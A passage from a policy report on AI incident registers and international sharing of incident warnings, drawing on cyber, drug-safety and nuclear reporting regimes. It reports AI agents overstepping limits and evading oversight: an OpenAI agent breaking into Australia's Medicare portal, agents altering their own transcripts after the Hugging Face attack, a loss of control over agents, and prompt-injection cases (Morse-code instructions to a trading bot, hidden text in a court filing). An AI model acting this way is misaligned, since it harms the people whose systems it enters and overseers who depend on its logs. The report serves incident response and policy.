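A single well-documented record can prove that a type of failure is possible, even if the register is incomplete. Atherton's list includes a trading bot that reportedly transferred $200,000 in digital tokens after someone sent it instructions in Morse code, and a Brazilian court filing with hidden text meant to manipulate the court's AI system. Developers of similar products can test for both failures without knowing how common they are.

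Similar records can point to a shared cause. In March 2026, delivery robots from two companies crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart. One had reportedly failed to detect the glass. The two crashes don't show how often these robots have accidents, but they are reason enough for every operator to check how its sensors handle glass.

Reading the records closely can also reveal changes that the monthly counts miss. From the self-driving records, Abraham and colleagues identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and the 2023 accident that led to Cruise's withdrawal. These events marked real changes in how many cars were on the road. However, the researchers already knew the industry's history, which made this easier than spotting a turning point as it happens.

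Trends within one register can be informative if its methods and the reporting rate stay the same. If a register always records 20% of incidents, a rise from 200 to 300 reports means a rise from 1,000 to 1,500 incidents, and an analyst can work out the 50% increase without knowing the 20%. But few registers have been that stable. Press attention has grown, editors have searched new regions, and new laws have started to require reports. Counts for recent months may also be incomplete, because self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the AI Incident Database.

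Current data cannot support rankings of companies or countries. McGregor's *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) points out that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from documenting their failures. The public record therefore favours companies that look for few problems and publish only some of those they find. OpenAI has published 19 cases of misbehaving agents; a rival that has published none might have safer agents, worse monitoring or more concern about legal risk. To compare them fairly, a regulator would need both companies to use the same definition, search their logs equally thoroughly and state how many tasks their agents had run.

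## Using pooled reports for coordinated policy

A government can act on incident reports without knowing whether AI is becoming more dangerous overall. One credible report can justify warning other companies about a flaw, but a new law needs much more evidence. Officials who apply the same standard of proof to both will either send warnings too late or write rules based on a single news story.

### What each kind of action requires

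| Action | Who takes it | Evidence needed | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent warning | A regulator or cyber response team | One credible report, with technical traces that others can look for | A few hours of checking, though people ignore warnings after too many false ones |
| Fix for all of one supplier's customers | The supplier, sometimes under orders | The exact product and version, a cause that someone has reproduced, and a tested fix | Disruption, and a fault that comes back |
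| Changed standard | A standards body | Several investigated cases with the same cause, or one whose cause clearly exists in many systems | Every company pays for a safeguard that doesn't work |
| New rule | A legislature or regulator | How often the failure occurs, how much harm it does, why existing rules missed it and what compliance would cost | Years of expense, because laws are hard to undo |
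| Joint response by several states | Governments acting together | A finding about who or what was responsible that will survive a challenge, and permission to share the proof | Diplomatic damage |

The attack on Hugging Face provided enough evidence for some of these actions but not others. The company's notice of 16 July could support a warning even though nobody yet knew whose agents were involved, since other model-hosting sites could search their own logs for similar activity. JFrog needed the details of the flaw in its software before it could protect its customers. The finding that agents had altered their own transcripts could support a standard requiring logs that agents can't edit, because any developer whose agents gain administrator access has the same problem. But nobody could have used this one case to show that such escapes were becoming more common.

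Legislators often act on a single case. That is reasonable when the case reveals a gap in the law, for example that nobody had to report a serious event. But one case is a much poorer guide to how many companies a new duty should cover.

### Five countries with one report each

Suppose five countries each receive one report of an AI customer service agent deleting users' records, and each country issues an alert only after three reports of the same failure. On its own, no country would issue one. If they pooled their reports, they would have five, and all of them could warn the agent's users.

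Pooling also collects the mistakes. Some reports blame an AI system for a user's error or for an unrelated fault. Suppose that each country receives, on average, one such mistaken report every two years for any given combination of product and failure. If the reports arrive independently, the chance of getting at least three in a year is

**1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)**

where *m* is the average number of reports a year. For one country, *m* is 0.5 and the chance is 1.4%. For five countries together, *m* is 2.5 and the chance is 46%.

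The last column below assumes a real failure that adds an average of one report per country in the year.

| Arrangement | Reports needed for an alert | Chance of a false alert | Chance of catching a real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country alone | 3 | 1.4% | 19% |
| Five countries pooling | 3 | 46% | 98% |
| Five countries pooling | 7 | 1.4% | 62% |

A country tracking 200 combinations of product and failure would issue about three false alerts a year on its own. If the pool kept the threshold at three reports, it would issue about 91, and every member would receive all of them. Raising the threshold to seven reports would bring false alerts back to about three a year and still catch far more real failures than one country could alone. But the five reports in the original example would no longer trigger an alert.

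A better design would use two steps. Three pooled reports would prompt investigators to contact each other and compare logs, which would waste little effort if the reports turned out to be unrelated. A public alert would follow only if they found a common cause. The process would also catch duplicates, such as entries in five registers based on the same news story, which together count as only one piece of evidence.

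### Known flaws with repair dates

When CISA introduced its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities in November 2021, it said attackers had used fewer than 4% of known software flaws. A flaw enters the catalogue if it has a CVE number, if reliable evidence shows that attackers are using it, and if there is a clear remedy, usually an update from the supplier. CISA does not need to know how many organisations the attackers have hit.

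A binding order issued with the catalogue gave civilian federal agencies a deadline for repairing each flaw. The default deadline was two weeks for recent flaws and six months for those numbered before 2021, and CISA could shorten either. The order did not apply to private companies, but many use the list to decide what to fix first. In 2023, CISA reported that agencies repaired catalogued flaws an average of nine days sooner than other flaws, and 36 days sooner when the affected system faced the internet. Some of that difference might have appeared without the order, because security teams tend to work faster when they know attackers are using a flaw.

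AI authorities could copy the entry test for a catalogue of confirmed AI failures. Each entry would list the product, the evidence that the failure had happened in real use, and the remedy. Governments could then set repair dates for their own departments without passing a law that binds the whole industry. The remedy would be the hardest condition to meet, because developers often have no reliable fix for a model's behaviour. It might instead be to remove a tool or cut off internet access. Repair dates would matter most for open-weight models, which run on thousands of separate machines. A developer that hosts its own model can change it for every customer at once.

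### Europe's cyber networks

The EU separates technical cooperation from crisis management. National cyber response teams exchange technical details and help each other respond to attacks through the CSIRTs Network. A second network, EU-CyCLONe, brings together officials who manage large cyber crises and brief ministers. Under NIS2, an authority that learns of a significant incident affecting other member states must inform them and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each country also sends ENISA an anonymised summary of its incidents every three months, so the same reports can support immediate warnings and slower analysis.

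These actions can require very different evidence, as two cases show. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software built into a huge number of products. No single country could say which products were affected. The Dutch cybersecurity centre kept a public list that other teams could use and add to, and it was useful even while incomplete. In February 2022, an attack on the satellite company Viasat disabled modems across Europe as Russia invaded Ukraine. Technical responders had to act within hours, and they could warn modem owners without proving who was responsible. The EU needed that proof to accuse a state, and it did not formally blame Russia until 10 May, about 11 weeks after the attack.

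Reports of break-ins by AI agents could go through these networks now, because victims already report intrusions to the same national teams. However, the AI Act does not require the AI Office to pass a developer's report to those teams, so the Commission would have to arrange that. The networks would be little help with discrimination or psychological harm, because cyber responders have no particular expertise in either.

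### Drug safety

After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in many countries, the World Health Organization began an international monitoring programme in 1968. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to national centres. The centres send coded reports to a shared database run by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. The database now holds more than 40 million reports.

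Analysts first look for drugs and reactions that appear together more often than expected. If *D* of the database's *N* reports mention the drug and *R* mention the reaction, the number expected to mention both is *D* × *R* ÷ *N*. The centre compares this with the number observed:

**score = log₂ ((observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5))**

For example, a pooled register of AI incidents might hold 10,000 reports, of which 400 concern one model and 100 concern agents that ignored a command to stop. Analysts would expect four reports to involve both. If they found 16, the score would be log₂ (16.5 ÷ 4.5), or about 1.9, which means the combination is almost four times as common as expected.

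Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts keeps a single odd report from causing alarm. One observed report against 0.01 expected is a ratio of 100, but the formula reduces it to about three. Experts use high scores only to decide which reports to read. They look for other explanations before telling national regulators about a possible problem, and the regulators decide what to do about it.

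The case of the flu vaccine Pandemrix shows the remaining steps. In August 2010, Sweden and Finland received reports of narcolepsy, a disabling sleep disorder, in young people who had been given the vaccine. The European Medicines Agency opened a review that month. Studies then found that the risk was six to 13 times as high in vaccinated children as in unvaccinated children, or roughly three to seven extra cases per 100,000 people vaccinated. In July 2011, the agency recommended restricting the vaccine's use in people under 20. The reports were enough to start a review, but the restriction depended on the studies.

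The scoring method suits AI because it works without knowing how often people use each model, though every register must identify products and failures in the same way. Publicity can distort the scores. If a lawsuit over one chatbot leads its users to report the same complaint, the score will rise even if the chatbot hasn't changed. AI has few equivalents of the health records that let researchers compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children, so developers would have to supply usage data before regulators could take the last step.

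### Nuclear events

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. It runs from level 1 to level 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Assessors consider harm to people and the environment, the loss of barriers inside a plant, and the failure of *defence in depth*, the layers of protection that should prevent an accident. Because of the last category, they can give a high rating to an event that hurt nobody.

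The scale helps governments and the public understand an event quickly, but a rating lacks the detail other operators need to know which parts to inspect. Engineers learn more from a separate, confidential system, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, in which countries describe what failed at their plants and why.

Severity ratings and detailed reports both have limits. Early ratings can be too low. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 in March 2011, then raised it to 5 and, a month after the accident, to 7. Detailed reports can fail to prompt action. In 1991, French engineers found a leak from cracks in the lid of a reactor vessel at Bugey, and France later replaced many of its reactor lids. US regulators and operators knew of the problem but judged it less urgent. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from leaking coolant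 had eaten a large hole in the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the reactor's pressure. Nobody was hurt, and the event was rated level 3.

An AI scale could use the defence-in-depth category. It would rate OpenAI's loss of control over its agents in May by which protections failed, even though the agents did no known damage. The rest of the nuclear scale would be harder to adapt because reactors are few, licensed and broadly similar, whereas AI failures range from stolen passwords to suicides. The two reviewers in MIT's tests agreed only modestly on the severity of AI incidents, so an AI scale would need tested rating instructions before ministers relied on it.

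### Does reporting improve outcomes?

The most useful studies concern US data breach laws. States adopted them at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that data breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect.

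Kesari's 2023 study, the source of the 10% reduction mentioned earlier, separated the laws by what they required. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose complaints had previously followed a similar path. Laws that only required companies to notify consumers had little effect, as did provisions that let consumers sue. Requiring companies to tell a state regulator produced the 10% reduction. Laws that made companies report even low-risk breaches were associated with 4% more complaints.

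That last result fits the worry about false alarms, since people who receive many trivial notices may ignore an important one. Another possible explanation is that notices prompt more victims to complain. Both studies rely on complaints, and many victims never make one. The studies also measure a single kind of harm under laws that apply to almost every business. They are decent evidence that a report to a regulator can change what companies do, but the 10% figure is not a forecast for AI.

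Reports achieve little if the recipient can't connect them. By 2007, the US road-safety regulator had dozens of complaints and company reports about airbags that failed to open in certain General Motors cars, including in four fatal crashes. An official proposed an investigation, but a review panel compared the cars with similar models and saw no clear trend. The regulator already had a Wisconsin police officer's report linking one crash to the ignition switch, which could slip out of position and disable the airbags. GM began recalling the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

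Secrecy can have a similar effect. In 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that manufacturers had sent the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least 1.1 million reports of device problems since 2016 through a channel the public could not see. Surgeons who checked the public database for a surgical stapler's record would have missed most of its malfunctions. The FDA then closed the channel and released the data.

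The road-safety regulator needed someone to compare its files with the right technical question in mind, and surgeons needed access to information the device regulator already had. More reports would not have solved either problem, so an AI office should budget for analysts before it widens its reporting duties.

### Ninety-two days after the Medicare breach

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal shows what happens when there is no working channel between a developer and a foreign government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from government documents released to parliament on 23 November.

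| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending fails to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email during a daily check | 84 |
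| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

The agent ran inside OpenAI without the safeguards that public models normally have. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information. OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

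OpenAI caused most of the delay by being slow to find the breach and then slow to report it. But the Australian government also took almost 36 hours to notice the email, which arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning. Because the email described a "security vulnerability", staff handled it as a routine technical tip. They checked the flaw competently, but the agencies that might have recognised a wider problem with AI agents heard nothing for another four days.

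The eight-item first notice proposed earlier would have had OpenAI state that an AI agent had already broken in, and name the country and the date. That would have been hard to mistake for an ordinary bug report. A named contact in each government would also have helped. OpenAI apparently had no obvious Australian office to call, and Services Australia had no reason to expect such a message.

The case also mattered to other governments, because an agent that breaks into one health portal may try others. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. He also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, but a speech is a slow and imprecise way to warn other countries'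 security teams.

According to Information Age, the case has already led to a government task force and a rapid review, and it strengthened the government's argument for AI safety legislation in 2027. The timeline supports having a single government contact and a deadline for telling victims. It offers much less guidance on which AI products the new law should cover.

### What governments have built so far

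The EU has the only binding arrangement for sharing AI incident reports between countries. Once Article 73 of the AI Act applies, a national authority that receives a report about a high-risk system will have seven days to take appropriate measures, such as a recall. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. Neither this process nor the AI Office's process for general-purpose models automatically informs countries outside the EU.

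The incident monitor that the OECD describes as an evidence base for policymakers mainly collects news, and it can't give a government the confidential details needed to protect a system. The OECD also runs the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima Process, which began in 2023. Companies use the framework to describe how they manage risk, so that others can compare their methods, but it wasn't designed for reporting individual failures.

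National AI institutes have their own network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It launched in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and Singapore. China is not a member. The network works mainly on testing methods. Its members have much of the expertise needed to interpret an incident report, but most can't compel a company to provide one.

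In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel summarises research and the dialogue is for discussion, so neither is set up to receive urgent warnings.

Political support for sharing incident reports grew quickly after the summer of 2026. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) when it appeared on 21 September. The signatories ask governments for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" and suggest exploring a new international institution. The original signatories included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States or China. About 30 countries had signed by 2 November, according to the Slovak news site Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby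 sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

**Singapore has made the most practical proposal.** On 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told a virtual meeting of 22 countries and the Commission that interested governments should start a pilot. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) explains that these governments would agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then test ways to exchange it securely before considering a wider system. The pilot would include near misses that existing laws don't cover. Wong also argued that businesses and governments see failures when they use AI, while most safety information still comes from developers.

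The pilot would be voluntary. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, said experts would continue the talks but set no timetable. The pilot's main weakness is that most frontier developers are in the United States or China. Without those governments, members would depend on what victims noticed and what companies chose to tell them. The pilot would still have been useful in September, when Australia could have sent 20 other governments a technical warning as soon as it confirmed the flaw.

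France has pursued a parallel effort. President Emmanuel Macron said that participants in talks in Paris supported faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents (Open Magazine, *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, 2026). The resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), published on 10 November, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a Paris Call that promises ways to shut systems down, but the French safety group CeSIA objected that the call "lacks teeth" (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

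### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September to create a channel for AI-related incidents, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The two governments' statements, which the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* channel (2026), also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement.

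US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the US and Chinese governments to be able to alert each other quickly when one of their own country's models is involved in a serious incident. But as of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because a warning can be delivered and still go unread, as the Medicare email did for more than a day after it reached a working address.

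China has generally presented AI governance as a task for the UN and bodies open to all countries. In July 2025, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. China takes part in neither the September call nor the institutes' network, so the channel with Washington may be its most direct way to exchange incident warnings with the other leading AI power.

The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding. If a US company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack. A quick message that the agent had escaped from a test would give officials another explanation to check. But they would have reason to doubt it, because a government behind a real attack could send the same message. The sender would need to provide evidence, such as logs that matched the victim's records.

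### Proposals from the Athens Roundtable

Specialists knew about some of these gaps before the break-ins of 2026. In December 2025, the Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and law held that year in London, brought together 36 experts from 12 countries to discuss serious incidents. Its organiser, The Future Society, published their ideas in *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* and noted that the proposals had notable support but did not represent a consensus.

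For cooperation between countries, the main proposals were:

- shared repositories, so that governments can spot patterns across borders;
- trusted intermediaries that receive sensitive reports and pass on anonymised lessons;
- secure channels for incidents that affect several jurisdictions;
- systems that can exchange reports without requiring every country to adopt the same laws;
- money and training for countries that lack the capacity to handle incidents.

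Participants disagreed about how far to harmonise the rules. Some feared that companies would exploit differences between countries, while others doubted that governments with different risks and resources could agree on one standard. The proposal for connected systems is a sensible compromise, and the success of the common format for financial incidents supports it.

The Future Society also warns that many response plans exist only on paper, and recommends regular exercises. A drill in which OpenAI tried to report an invented breach to the Australian government might have revealed the problem with the public inbox. The Future Society also finds that AI institutes have technical knowledge but no enforcement powers, while many regulators have enforcement powers but lack technical knowledge. Australia's AI Safety Institute waited nine days for news of the Medicare breach, which suggests that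 institutes and regulators also need a duty to inform each other.

### What a minimal agreement could cover

Secrecy is a serious obstacle to pooling more reports. A detailed report may explain how to break into a system that hasn't been fixed. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within 48 hours, and researchers at the Atlantic Council have traced how those reports can reach China's intelligence service. US agencies also keep some software flaws secret for their own use. Neither government is likely to give the other a full account of a weakness it could exploit or might need to defend.

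Rival governments have further reasons to stay silent about incidents. A report may reveal how capable an unreleased model is, or embarrass a company that a government regards as a national asset. The developer's home country may also worry that an alert will cost it sales, and competing countries may use the alert as an excuse to favour their own products. Hoefer notes that the White House task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but these disclosures go to Washington, and foreign victims have no right to be told anything.

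Countries with these interests are unlikely to exchange full reports, but they could still send each other short warnings. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Five months later, governments on both sides of the Cold War adopted a convention requiring countries to notify others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross a border. Reporting accidents that involved nuclear weapons was voluntary, which made the convention easier for the military powers to accept.

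An AI agreement on that model could have five parts:

1. Each country names an office that answers at any hour and knows whom to call at home.
2. The duty covers only a few events, such as an agent breaking into a system abroad, the theft of a frontier model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model that could reach other countries.
3. A government that learns of such an event warns the affected countries within 24 hours, giving only what they need to protect themselves.
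4. The recipient acknowledges the warning within hours and does not use it as grounds for trade restrictions.
5. The offices test the system together twice a year.

The arrangement would not cover military systems, training methods or the full investigation report. Companies would reveal few secrets, because an affected government mainly needs to know what the agent accessed and how to block it.

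The nuclear convention also shows how such a promise can fail. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air. The evidence pointed to a source in southern Russia, but Russia denied responsibility and no country reported an accident. Governments knew about the release only because they had their own detectors. For AI, the equivalent of those detectors would be victims' logs, outside researchers and registers that governments don't control, so an agreement between states would have to work alongside these sources.

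It would also depend on domestic law, since a government can't pass on an event that its companies haven't reported. If OpenAI had been obliged to tell US authorities within 24 hours of documenting the Medicare breach, and those authorities had been obliged to tell Australia within another 24 hours, the warning would have arrived by 14 August, 27 days before the email and 36 days before the prime minister's office heard. OpenAI would still have taken 54 days to find the breach.
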